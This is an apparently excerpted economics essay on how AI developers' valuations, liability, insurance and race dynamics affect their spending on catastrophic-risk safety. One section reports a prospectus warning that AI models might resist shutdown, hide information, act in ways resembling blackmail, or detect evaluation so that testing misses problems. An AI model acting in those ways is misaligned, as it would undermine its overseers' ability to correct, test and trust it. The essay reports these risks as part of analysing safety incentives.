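These values are close to Anthropic's valuations in September 2025 and on its first day of trading. At OpenAI's valuation of $1.25 trillion, the ratio is 5. In this model, a high valuation makes a company much more careful, but the company still accepts several times too much risk.

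*AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design* (Baker, 2026) reaches a similar result for a company worth $800 billion and a cyberattack that does $5 trillion of damage. Baker assumes the company can lose only $400 billion, because much of its value is goodwill that would disappear before the bills reached $800 billion. If the attack has a 1-in-10,000 chance of happening, the expected damage is $500 million, but the company's own expected loss is only $40 million. If risk falls with spending in much the same way as above, the company spends $13.3 million on safety, while the best amount for society would be $35.2 million.

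Baker was responding to the policy analyst Dean Ball, who argued that companies have "little incentive" to avoid such catastrophes because a large enough one would bankrupt them anyway. Baker answered that the incentive is real but too small. In the model, even the smaller company in the table would pay $2.6 billion to protect itself, which supports Baker's view.

### How much depends on the assumptions

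The ratio improves from 30 to 3.9 only if the possible harm stays at $5 trillion while the company grows. The harm may grow too. Investors value Anthropic more highly partly because its models have improved, and better models can probably do more damage. If the harm also grew tenfold, to $50 trillion, the ratio would go back to 30.

The company must also know how large the risk is. If its managers underestimate the chance of a disaster by a factor of ten, they will stop spending on safety when the true risk is ten times higher than they intended, which would cancel the benefit of a tenfold rise in valuation. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, thinks this kind of error is likely in frontier AI because the industry is young and has many venture-backed start-ups and optimistic founders.

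Safety spending may also reach diminishing returns sooner than the formula implies. If the company has to double its total spending each time it halves the risk, the ratio falls to the square root of its earlier value, or about 5.4 for the smaller company and 2 for the larger. The company accepts less excess risk because the extra money society wants it to spend would reduce risk by less.

Finally, the model assumes that a company can spend money on safety without losing any sales. A real company may have to delay a product to make it safe. With no rivals, the delay only postpones revenue, but competition makes it more expensive because a rival may release its product first.

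### What happened with banks

No AI disaster has destroyed a company yet, so nobody can check the model directly. But economists have tested the same idea on banks.

A bank's owners keep the profit when a risky loan pays off, but a deposit insurer covers much of the loss if the bank fails, so the owners have a reason to gamble. A valuable charter, the licence to operate as a bank, discourages this because the owners lose it if the bank fails. American laws used to limit where banks could open branches, which protected existing banks from competition and made their charters valuable. As states relaxed the limits, charters lost value, and many more banks failed in the 1980s.

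The economist Michael Keeley connected these events in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (1990). He compared the market value of large American banks with their book value, because share prices reflect the value of a charter and accounts mostly leave it out. Banks with more valuable charters held more capital to absorb losses. They also paid less interest on large uninsured deposits, which suggests that depositors with money at risk thought them safer. Rebecca Demsetz, Marc Saidenberg and Philip Strahan found a similar pattern in *Banks with Something to Lose* (1996), using data from the early 1990s.

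This is good evidence that owners with more to lose can become more cautious, but it may not carry over to AI companies. A bank that takes too much risk usually hurts other people by failing, and its owners then lose their charter too. An AI model could seriously harm other people without ruining its developer. Regulators also inspect banks and can close weak ones, while nobody in the United States has comparable powers over AI developers.

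A bank charter was valuable because it protected steady profits, which the bank could keep by being careful. Anthropic's valuation depends mostly on profits it has yet to earn from products it has yet to build, so being careful protects that value only if it doesn't stop the company from building those products.

The 2008 financial crisis complicates even the evidence on banks, because several very profitable banks made large, risky investments and suffered heavy losses. Natalya Martynova, Lev Ratnovski and Razvan Vlahu offer an explanation in *Bank Profitability and Risk-Taking* (2015). A profitable bank has more to lose, but it can also borrow more and so make larger risky investments outside its main business. A high valuation could similarly let an AI company raise money to train more powerful systems. In the model, p0 would then rise along with V.

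### What shareholders cannot lose

Shareholders have limited liability, so they can lose only what they paid for their shares. Someone who bought an Anthropic share at the offering price of $83 can lose at most $83, however much harm the company does. If the company can't pay all the damages a court orders, the court can't make the shareholders pay the rest.

The company couldn't cover the largest possible harms either. If Anthropic gave the victims of a $5 trillion disaster all of the roughly $250 billion it had after its share sales, they would receive about five cents for each dollar they lost. They would probably receive less, since suppliers and other creditors would have claims too.

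A person is "judgment-proof" if he can't pay the damages a court orders. The economist Steven Shavell analysed the consequences in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Someone who can lose at most $10,000 treats a $1 million accident as if it did only $10,000 of damage, so he takes too little care. He also has little reason to buy liability insurance, because most of the coverage would be for damages he would never have paid.

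The right to sue therefore adds nothing to the company's incentive in the table, because the disaster has already destroyed all its value and left nothing for a court to take. The right to sue matters much more for harms the company survives. Suppose a model helps criminals steal $50 billion, and the developer loses $1 billion in cancelled contracts. Without liability, the developer would accept about 51 times the level of risk that is best for society. If it had to pay for the whole theft, it would accept that best level.

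A high valuation alone does little to prevent harms of this size, because the developer loses $1 billion whether it is worth $175 billion or $1.75 trillion. But a higher valuation increases the amount victims could collect in court. A company worth $175 billion could not pay a $500 billion judgment, while one worth $1.75 trillion might be able to by selling new shares, if investors still had confidence in it. BP paid more than $60 billion after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010 and stayed in business. Victims would still have to convince a court that the AI company was responsible, which may be hard if a criminal used its model.

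Some shareholders would bear part of the wider harm through their other investments. A pension fund that owns Anthropic's shares usually owns shares in hundreds of other companies, and a $5 trillion disaster would hurt those too. The fund should therefore want more safety spending than Anthropic's own value justifies. But funds like this don't control Anthropic, which has given a company owned by its founders 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters.

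### When debts make a gamble attractive

Large debts can turn limited liability into a reason to take risks. Suppose a bakery is worth $100,000 and the baker owes a lender $90,000, so her own stake is $10,000. She could gamble the business on an untested product, which is equally likely to succeed and raise the bakery's value to $150,000 or fail and lower it to $30,000. The average is $90,000, less than the bakery is worth now, so the gamble is a bad one overall.

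The baker should take it anyway if she cares only about money. Success would leave her with $60,000 after repaying the loan, and failure would leave her with nothing, so her average stake rises from $10,000 to $30,000. The lender's average falls from $90,000 to $60,000. Michael Jensen and William Meckling described this conflict between owners and lenders in *Theory of the Firm* (1976).

An AI company with hundreds of billions of dollars in computing commitments could face the same temptation. If the alternative were bankruptcy, releasing a poorly tested model might be a gamble worth taking for its shareholders. At present, Anthropic's shareholders have far too much to lose to take that gamble. That could change if the company's valuation collapsed while its commitments remained. Anthropic's share price has already swung widely, so a large fall is quite possible.

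Companies close to financial distress don't always take more risks. In *Do Firms Engage in Risk-Shifting?* (2016), Erik Gilje found that oil and gas producers took fewer risks as they approached distress, especially if their bank loans came with strict conditions. It isn't clear that companies that rent computers to AI developers would set similar conditions about safety testing, or would notice if a developer cut the testing.

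A government rescue would also reduce what the company stands to lose. Trout lists the prospect of a bailout among the reasons companies take too little care, and asks whether the frontier AI industry is already too big to fail. A higher valuation could make a rescue more likely, because more investors and suppliers would suffer from a collapse. The effect may be modest, since a rescue doesn't always protect shareholders. When the US government rescued the insurer AIG in 2008, it took almost 80% of the company.

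### Would the developers die too?

Some people argue that an existential disaster is not a normal externality, because if AI killed everyone, the people who built it would also die. A factory owner who pollutes a river can avoid the harm by living upstream, but an AI developer could not escape this kind of disaster. On this view, developers who understood the danger would have no selfish reason to cause a disaster, and the main problem is that nobody knows how dangerous the technology is. The remedy would be research into the risks, rather than a tax or a fine.

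Developers' incentive to prevent a disaster depends on how each person's own risk compares with what that person stands to gain. The usual argument is that developers bear only a tiny share of the harm. If ten people make the important decisions at a company and a disaster kills everyone, their deaths would be about one in 800 million of the total. This argument is incomplete because most people care a great deal about their own deaths.

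A founder of an AI company faces the same danger from AI as an outsider but gains much more from accepting it. Anthropic's seven founders own shares worth more than $20 billion each on average at the offering price. Someone in that position might accept a 1% chance of death in return for a fortune, a place in history and perhaps a cure for cancer. An outsider might expect AI to be worth only $1,000 to her. American regulators value the prevention of one death at roughly $10 million or a little more, and by that standard she should accept a risk of no more than about 1 in 10,000, which is a hundred times smaller than the founder's.

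This argument is weaker if AI brings enormous benefits to everyone. A person with an incurable disease might accept a larger risk than a healthy founder would. But a disaster would deprive future generations, who have no say in the decision, of their chance to exist. A higher valuation doesn't resolve these differences. It makes the founders richer if they succeed, but they still have only their own lives to lose in a disaster.

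Developers would die too if humanity went extinct, so they have a strong reason to avoid extinction risks that they recognise. Ignorance and overconfidence therefore probably matter more for extinction than for smaller disasters. But even a well-informed developer could reasonably choose more risk than everyone else would want.

### What Anthropic tells its investors

Anthropic's prospectus gives some idea of which losses the company expects to bear. It describes models that could "resist shutdown", hide information or behave in ways "resembling blackmail", according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. Anthropic also concedes that it can't fully test for these problems, because a model may detect it is being evaluated. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports the company's warning that its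 models might improve too quickly for adequate safety measures.

Anthropic could suffer even if another company caused the disaster. It tells investors that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could lead to a public backlash and "sweeping regulatory responses". This makes its own safety work less valuable to it than the model implies, because part of the danger to its $1.75 trillion valuation comes from AI that other companies control.

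Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors who said it had used their books to train its models without permission. A court approved the settlement in July 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Book Settlement Leaves A Wider Copyright Fight Ahead*. Anthropic had paid $300 million in 2025 and still owed $1.2 billion at the end of June 2026. Music publishers, Canadian news publishers and the website Reddit are also suing, and Anthropic gives no estimate of what all these cases could cost.

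While the authors' case was still open, Anthropic's lawyers told the court that the damages could be "potentially business-threatening", as quoted in *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*. The case settled for $1.5 billion, about 0.8% of the company's value in September 2025 and less than 0.1% of its value when it listed. Anthropic still has a financial reason to avoid a bill of that size, but such a bill no longer threatens its survival.

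Insurance did not cover the whole settlement. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) also reports that Anthropic has given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses without limit. Businesses normally give indemnities like these to customers or partners. They give Anthropic more reason to avoid some harms, but a stranger hurt by a Claude model could not rely on one.

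National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* quotes Anthropic's warning that it may be unable to buy insurance for some AI risks on reasonable terms, or at all. Anthropic adds that no single insurer, and potentially not even "the insurance industry in the aggregate", may be able to provide enough cover for a catastrophe. Anthropic is essentially describing the judgment-proof problem from the company's side.

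Companies list every risk they can think of, partly because shareholders can sue over the ones they leave out, so these statements shouldn't be read as estimates of probability. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that long lists are common. Companies also face pressure to say less about risks. Chakravorti notes Anthropic's concern that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation", and Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. The draft prospectus gave no figure for safety spending, so an investor couldn't use it to compare that spending with the size of the risk.

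### Would compulsory insurance help?

Insurance can solve part of the judgment-proof problem because the company pays before anything goes wrong. If a law required the developer in the model to insure against harm to others, and the insurer based the premium on how careful the developer was, each reduction in risk would reduce the premium. The developer would then behave as if it could lose V plus the amount of cover.

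The effect depends on how much cover the law requires. The table shows the risk a company would accept at different amounts of cover, as a multiple of the socially best risk, again for $5 trillion of harm.

| Required cover | Company worth $175 billion | Company worth $1.75 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 3.9 |
| $16 billion | 27 | 3.8 |
| $100 billion | 19 | 3.6 |
| $1 trillion | 4.4 | 2.5 |

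The Price-Anderson Act requires American nuclear operators to buy insurance and share the cost of a serious accident, which gives the industry roughly $16 billion of cover. That amount would hardly change a trillion-dollar AI company's incentive to prevent a disaster. Cover of $100 billion would have more effect on a smaller developer's incentive, but companies might be unable to comply with a law that required $1 trillion.

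Insurers currently offer much less. OpenAI had about $300 million of cover for new AI risks in October 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds to cover multi-billion dollar AI*, which cites the Financial Times. By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies across 49 US states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. An exclusion lets an insurer refuse to pay for a particular kind of harm.

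Insurers may get better at pricing AI risk. Semafor compares AI with cyberattacks, which insurers struggled to price in the 2010s because they had little past data. They lost a lot of money, then raised premiums, narrowed their policies and built better models of the risk. But they learned from many separate attacks, and learning about AI catastrophes in the same way would require many catastrophes to happen first.

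Lack of insurance can stop a business from operating. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* says that activities nobody will insure are "effectively prohibited" for most companies. The largest AI developers have been an exception because they have enough money to operate without insurance. A compulsory insurance law would end that exception. If it required more cover than insurers were willing to sell, it would in effect ban development of the technology, which some supporters might welcome but legislators may not intend.

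The better case for compulsory insurance is that insurers might reduce the risk themselves. They can inspect a company, refuse to cover it until it improves, or pay for safety research. Material from the Institute for Law & AI gives the example of fire-resistant houses. A homeowner who makes her house fire-resistant doesn't gain from the protection this gives her neighbours, but an insurer that covers the whole street would save money on every house, so it has more reason to pay for the work. An insurer of several AI developers could gain in the same way from a safety method that all of them used.

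Insurance can also make people careless, because someone else will pay for the damage, a problem economists call moral hazard. Trout argues that insurance improves safety only when the insurer's efforts outweigh this carelessness, and he lists many cases where they have not. Some insurers charged too little to win customers. Others encouraged box-ticking or helped clients hide information. An insurer that can't tell a careful AI company from a careless one would have to charge both the same premium, which would remove the reward for being careful.

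To avoid these failures, Trout proposes a law that covers only catastrophic risks and encourages the main developers to form one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, owned by its customers. A single insurer wouldn't have to compete by lowering its standards, and the developers would have a reason to watch each other. He would ban companies from relying on a captive, an insurer owned entirely by the company it covers. A captive's money comes from its owner, so it adds nothing to what the owner can pay. By October 2025, OpenAI had discussed setting one up. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and has an interest in the subject, though he says it did not fund his research.

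Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has suggested another way around the judgment-proof problem in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Courts could order extra damages when an AI system causes limited harm but could easily have caused a catastrophe. Suppose there are 1,000 such near misses for every $5 trillion disaster. Charging a company $5 billion for each near miss would give it the same expected cost as making it pay for the disaster, and a trillion-dollar company could afford each charge.

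This would extend liability to harms too large for any company or insurer to pay for, and would do so before they happened. The right charge is hard to set because it depends on how many near misses there are for each disaster, which no court has the data to estimate. If there were really 100, the right charge would be $50 billion. Companies would also have a strong reason to hide their near misses, so the proposal would work only if they had to report them.

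## How does the reward for arriving first affect safety?

A higher valuation makes a company without rivals more careful because it has more to lose. In a race, a higher valuation also gives the company more to win, which encourages it to take more risk. Under some conditions the two effects cancel exactly.

### Why a bigger prize can leave the choice unchanged

Suppose a company will be worth V1 if it reaches AGI first and V2 if a rival does, and that a disaster would leave it worth nothing. Its chance of avoiding a disaster is a, and its chance of arriving first is q. Its expected value is

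a × (q·V1 + (1 − q)·V2)

Going faster raises q and lowers a. Multiplying both V1 and V2 by ten multiplies the expected value at every speed by ten, so the best speed stays the same. The table shows this for a company choosing between two speeds.

| | Careful | Fast |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of avoiding a disaster | 98% | 90% |
| Chance of arriving first | 40% | 60% |
| Expected value if first place is worth $1.5 trillion and second $0.5 trillion | $0.88 trillion | $0.99 trillion |
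| Expected value if first place is worth $15 trillion and second $5 trillion | $8.8 trillion | $9.9 trillion |
| Expected value if first place is worth $1.1 trillion and second $0.9 trillion | $0.96 trillion | $0.92 trillion |

The company should go fast in the first two cases and be careful in the last, where first and second place are worth almost the same. With these probabilities, going fast is the better choice whenever first place is worth at least 54% more than second. If second place were worth nothing, the company would accept up to a 35% chance of disaster to raise its chance of winning from 40% to 60%.

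A valuation doesn't measure this gap. The same share price could reflect steady growth that doesn't depend on who leads, which would give managers little reason to hurry. It could also reflect a small chance of an enormous prize for arriving first, which would give them a very strong reason to hurry.

The cancellation is exact only if everything the company could lose grows with its valuation. The value founders place on their own lives doesn't grow with it, so a higher valuation makes the danger to them smaller relative to the reward and encourages them to move faster.

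### Safety that costs money and safety that costs time

In the one-company model, halving the risk cost $1 billion whatever the company was worth, so a more valuable company bought more safety. In a race, by contrast, the cost of a delay grows with the prize.

A safety measure that lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point would be worth about $1.75 billion to a company worth $175 billion and $17.5 billion to one worth $1.75 trillion. If the measure costs $5 billion, only the larger company will pay for it. But if it instead causes a delay that reduces the company's expected value by 2%, the smaller company would lose $3.5 billion and the larger one $35 billion, so neither will adopt it.

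A high valuation should therefore do more for safety work that mainly costs money, such as hiring researchers or guarding model weights, than for measures that require delay. But money also speeds up development. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, model developers competing for a high ranking, where each developer's payoff is its win rate minus the cost of its investment. In such a contest, a developer will never spend more than the prize is worth to it, and a bigger prize justifies more spending on capability. A higher valuation can increase both the safety budget and the capability research budget.

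### How rivals cut corners

The best-known early model of an AI race is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an Oxford University technical report published as a journal article in 2016. In the model, several teams try to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

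A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe success at 1 − e. Armstrong and his co-authors call e "enmity". For companies, it can represent the share of the prize that the loser misses. If e is 0.75, second place is worth a quarter of first. The model has no separate term for the size of the prize, because winning safely always counts as 1.

Suppose there are n teams and none of them knows anyone's capability, including its own. They all choose the same level of safety, so each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Each extra chance is worth s·e, the difference between its own safe success and a rival's. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it now faces an extra risk of ε. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss:

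s·e/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(e·n)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. With two teams and μ = 1, the chance of disaster is 50% when second place is worth nothing, 33% when second place is worth a quarter of first, and zero when it is worth half. A larger μ also lowers the risk, because the result then depends more on skill and less on skimping on safety.

This race is unusually harsh because a team with a tiny advantage is certain to win and only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relax both assumptions in a model of two states. They add luck, so a small lead only raises the chance of winning. They call a race more "decisive" if small leads raise that chance more. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a state gains more by cutting corners.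 The danger also rises if the loser's work can cause a disaster, because each side's safety then depends partly on the other's care, which gives it less reason to be careful itself.

### Would a shared disaster frighten everyone into caution?

Tan (2025) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that a larger possible disaster would not make competitors slow down. If a company would suffer equally from a disaster caused by its rival, it faces the same loss whether it deploys first or waits. The loss therefore doesn't affect its choice, which depends only on the difference between winning and losing. Tan calls the conditions in which companies deploy despite a negative expected value the "suicide region" and finds that this region grows as the disaster gets worse.

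Tan's result depends on the strong assumptions that second place is worth almost nothing and that waiting doesn't make a disaster less likely. Tan acknowledges that Abraham, Kavner and Moon reached a more hopeful result in 2025. In their model, both sides can remain cautious if the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of moving first. They study the choice before a race starts, while Tan assumes that the rival is already racing.

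The loss from a disaster also stops cancelling out if one company's restraint makes a disaster less likely overall. The company then has some reason to slow down, and the size of the danger affects its decision again.

### A model that separates the contest from the danger

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), by Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, estimates how much racing comes from the prize for arriving first. Gan models three identical companies during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

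Each company divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. In the baseline race, 45% goes to customers, 50% to capability research and 5% to safety research. Each company chooses only its share for capability research, which stays constant for the whole period. Total computing power doubles every six months, so a slower company has more of it when it reaches each later stage. Halving the capability research share from 50% to 25% therefore lengthens the takeoff period from 18 months to only 22.1 months.

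The danger has two sources. "State hazard" comes from having a model of a given capability in use, and it builds up every month. "Step hazard" comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet, and it builds up with each gain in capability. Safety knowledge reduces both:

hazard per month = (state hazard + step hazard × pace of progress) × e^(−safety knowledge)

A year of safety research at the baseline rate removes about 64% of the hazard at every later level of capability. Delay gives researchers time to learn, but it also prolongs exposure to dangerous models. In the baseline, the learning outweighs the added exposure. If researchers learned nothing from safety research, slowing down would increase the danger, and even companies under a common rule would not slow down.

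A catastrophe at any company destroys the value of all three. If there is none, each company keeps a basic value and one of them wins an additional prize. Each company's payoff is

chance of no catastrophe × discount for waiting × (basic value + prize × chance of winning)

The prize is three times the basic value, so the winner is worth four times as much as each loser. A company one year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with 33% if all three are level.

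Multiplying the prize and the basic value by the same number changes nothing, as in the earlier example. Changing the ratio between them has a large effect:

| Winner's value compared with a loser's | Computing power for capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 8.4% | 49% |
| 4 times (baseline) | 50% | 75% |
| 10 times | 95% | 81% |

The 95% is an upper limit because 5% always goes to safety. Halving the effect of a head start on the odds has the same result as lowering the winner's value from four times a loser's to two times.

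### What one more month costs

In Gan's model, a shared rule sets the same research share for all three companies, chosen to maximise their combined value. The companies all arrive together, so delay doesn't change who wins. Its only cost is the wait, which Gan assumes reduces the companies' value by 0.25% a month, or 3% a year. They should accept an extra month's delay if it lowers the total hazard over the whole period by at least 0.25 percentage points.

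A company that delays alone also loses some of its chance at the prize, which costs it another 2.5% of its expected value. The total cost is 2.75%. Its delay also removes only a third as much hazard as a delay by all three companies would. It will accept an extra month only at a point where a month's delay by everyone would lower the hazard by three times 2.75, or 8.25 points. That is 33 times the threshold under a common rule, which is why the results differ so much:

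| Case | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Separate companies, but speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The risk under a common rule falls further, to 4.1%, if every company must also use 25% of its computing power for safety. Without a limit on speed, the same requirement lowers the risk of the race only to 53.6%. The companies respond to the extra safety by raising their research share to 75%, which offsets part of the benefit.

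The share of the racing attributed to the prize for winning depends on which cause is removed first. If speed no longer affects who wins, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the reduction that a common rule achieves. If each company first has to count the danger it creates for its rivals, the chance falls to 33% while the contest continues, and removing the contest afterwards accounts for only 39% of the total reduction. The average of the two shares is 65%. The two causes are hard to separate because they multiply each other. A company that counts a third of the danger acts as if every gain from speed were three times larger.

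One company can't achieve much alone. If it cuts its research share to 0.06%, its rivals reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe is still 57%. Gan also applies the model to the White House accord of September 2026, in which AI companies committed to safety controls and audits. He expects the accord won't slow the race because it sets no limit on speed. In the model, companies would slow down without a rule if each published every capability finding immediately, since nobody could then get ahead. In practice, companies publish late and incompletely, and the findings would reach foreign rivals too.

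### How much is assumed

Gan took the 18-month length of a race and its 75% chance of catastrophe from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He then set the effect of a head start so that racing companies would choose a 50% research share. The first row of the table therefore describes the scenario, and only the other rows and the comparison between them are the model's own results.

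Gan repeated the exercise assuming a 25% chance of catastrophe when companies race. A common rule then lowers that chance to 3.8%, a reduction of 21 percentage points, compared with 69 in the original exercise. Racing companies require 6.9 times as much benefit from a month's delay as companies under a common rule, down from 33 times. The contest explains 69% of the reduction if he removes it first, but 44% on average. By the average measure, the danger that companies ignore becomes the larger cause.

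If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is even lower, below about 11.8%, the model can't be fitted to a 50% research share, because companies' impatience and the danger they ignore are enough to push them beyond that share without any prize for speed. Surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites give median estimates of 5% to 10%. Those estimates don't assume a fast takeoff, which would probably raise them, but they are low enough to cast doubt on the claim that the contest drives most of the racing.

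The fit also fails if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months. A shorter period concentrates the same danger in less time, so arriving sooner avoids more of it. A company whose rivals chose 50% would then do better by either almost stopping or going as fast as possible. The fit also fails if safety research is much less effective than the scenario assumes, or if more than about 79% of the danger comes from models in use.

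The discount rate of 3% a year also looks low for companies like these. At 10%, impatience and the ignored danger would account for 2.5 of the 8.25 points instead of 0.75, so the contest would account for less. The common rule counts only what the companies stand to lose. It leaves out harm to everyone else, which would favour going slower, and the public benefits of getting better AI sooner, which would favour going faster. The companies' income from customers during the takeoff period is also missing.

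The precise numbers therefore deserve little weight. The more robust finding is that companies race harder when the gap in value between the winner and the losers is larger. This also follows from the simple example and from the model by Armstrong and his co-authors.

### Is AGI winner-take-all?

Recent leads in AI capability have been short. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and no model since has led for much more than three months. The Decoder reports that the leading model has changed 17 times since February 2024 and that a model typically led for about seven weeks. In some of these changes, a company's new model replaced its own earlier one.

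Other followers are months behind the leaders. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14, according to Epoch AI. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found that models anyone can download trail the best closed models by four months. Their organisation's previous estimate, from October 2025, was three months, so followers aren't always catching up.

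A follower can catch up partly by copying the leader, and it has more to copy when it is further behind. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a companion paper by Gan, calculates how copying affects the size of the lead. If the leader advances by 3 units a month, the follower advances by 2 through its own research, and copying closes a quarter of the gap each month, the gap settles at 4 units. If the leader slows to 2.5 units a month, the gap shrinks to 2. The leader eventually falls behind only if it advances by less than the follower's own 2 units. A leader in this position can therefore slow down somewhat to be cautious and still stay ahead, but with a smaller lead.

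Money may protect a lead better than secret methods do. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes progress at the frontier mainly to computing power and finds that developers' own techniques contribute only modestly. A company that can keep buying more computing power than its rivals could therefore stay ahead, and a high share price helps it raise the money more cheaply. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) notes the argument that scale protects a lead, but counters that matching what a leader has already done is getting cheaper.

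Customers switch more slowly than the rankings change. In a survey reported in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), 72% of 139 ChatGPT users said it was the first AI assistant they had tried, and 56% had used it for more than 18 months. *State of AI* (2026), which studied usage on OpenRouter, a service offering many models, found that most users leave a model quickly but some stay for a long time. It suggests that those who stay are the users whose problem the model was the first to solve. Raman and colleagues find that usage is spreading across more developers as the top of the rankings becomes more crowded.

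OpenAI had the longest lead in capability and the best-known product, but its valuation went from nearly five times Anthropic's in May 2025 to little more than half of Anthropic's in December 2026. Being first with a chatbot therefore has not decided which company will win. Anthropic's current lead in valuation is also a poor measure of how much the eventual winner would gain, because each company's valuation is already an average over futures in which either one wins.

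AGI could still reward the leader far more than chatbots have, because AI that improves AI would make a short lead matter more. In Gan's baseline, the first half of the capability gain takes about 15 months and the second half about three. By his formulas, a company seven weeks behind the leader has about 2% of the capability range to make up at the start of the takeoff period and 35% when the leader finishes.

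Even then, the rival would finish seven weeks later. The winner would take everything only if it used those weeks to do something its rival couldn't undo, such as locking in customers, buying up the supply of chips or gaining military power. Tan assumes it could. No recent lead shows that it could, but no company has yet led in a technology of this kind.

Managers' beliefs about the size of the reward may affect safety more than its actual size, since they choose how fast to move before anyone knows how large it is. A company that wrongly expects the winner to take everything will cut the same corners on safety as one that expects this correctly.

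### Does knowing rivals' progress raise the risk?

Armstrong and his co-authors found, to their surprise, that information can make a race more dangerous. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| What each team knows | Second place worth nothing, μ = 2 | Second place worth half of first, μ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 33% | 56% |
| Every team's | 42% | 42% |

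A team that doesn't know any team's capability, including its own, can't tell whether cutting corners will help, so it takes less risk. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak. When everyone's capability is public, the leader takes risks if a rival is close behind. Openness is worse for safety than secrecy when losing matters more, but better when it matters less.

Emery-Xu and colleagues found that whether openness makes a race more dangerous depends on how much a small lead improves the chance of winning. When competitors know each other's capabilities, they take fewer safety risks if they are far apart and more if they are close together. The first effect is stronger unless a small lead nearly decides the race. In the main example, openness is more dangerous than secrecy once a lead equal to 7% of the range of possible capabilities gives more than about a 65%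 chance of winning.

Emery-Xu and his co-authors illustrate both effects with the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The United States believed it was far behind and built quickly, and by 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles while the Soviet Union had four. Accurate information might have calmed that race. The launch of Sputnik, also in 1957, intensified competition by showing the Americans that a close rival had just passed them, and they hurried to launch a satellite four months later. These cases fit the theory but don't test it, because Emery-Xu and his co-authors chose them as illustrations.

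Public rankings show that AI companies are closely matched. If being first is as decisive as Tan assumes, those rankings encourage companies to cut corners on safety. But the lead has changed hands often, which suggests that being first has been much less decisive so far. If so, reliable information about rivals probably reduces the risk on balance. That could change during a takeoff period, when a few weeks' lead might be worth far more.

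## Is safety better served by a few companies or by many?

If racing makes companies less careful, a market with fewer of them might be safer. Governments can influence the number of companies by allowing or blocking mergers and by funding projects of their own. Economic models differ on whether fewer competitors would help, and two papers with opposite results share an author.

### How concentrated the market is

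In autumn 2026, Anthropic accounted for about 57% of the combined annualised revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI, on the closest comparable figures. Shares of the whole market are harder to calculate because Google and Meta report their models' revenue together with that of their much larger businesses.

Surveys of business customers contradict each other. Menlo Ventures (2025) estimated that Anthropic took 40% of companies' spending on AI models that year, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. But *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, by the venture capital firm a16z, put OpenAI's share at about 56%. Menlo owns shares in Anthropic and a16z owns shares in OpenAI, so each firm ranked a company it had invested in first. Their samples also differed. According to EMARKETER's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality*, a16z surveyed 100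 chief information officers at very large companies. They expected Anthropic's share to be only 18% in 2026, which now looks far too low.

OpenAI's early lead among businesses did not last. Its share of business usage fell from 50% at the end of 2023 to 25% by mid-2025, according to Menlo's figures in National Law Review's *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI* (2025). By then Anthropic had risen to 32%, and Google had 20%, Meta 9% and DeepSeek 1%.

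The market looks much less concentrated if we measure the text that models process instead of the money customers spend. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, handled more than half of the text on the developer platform Vercel in August 2026, up from 13% in April. Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the spending there, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*.

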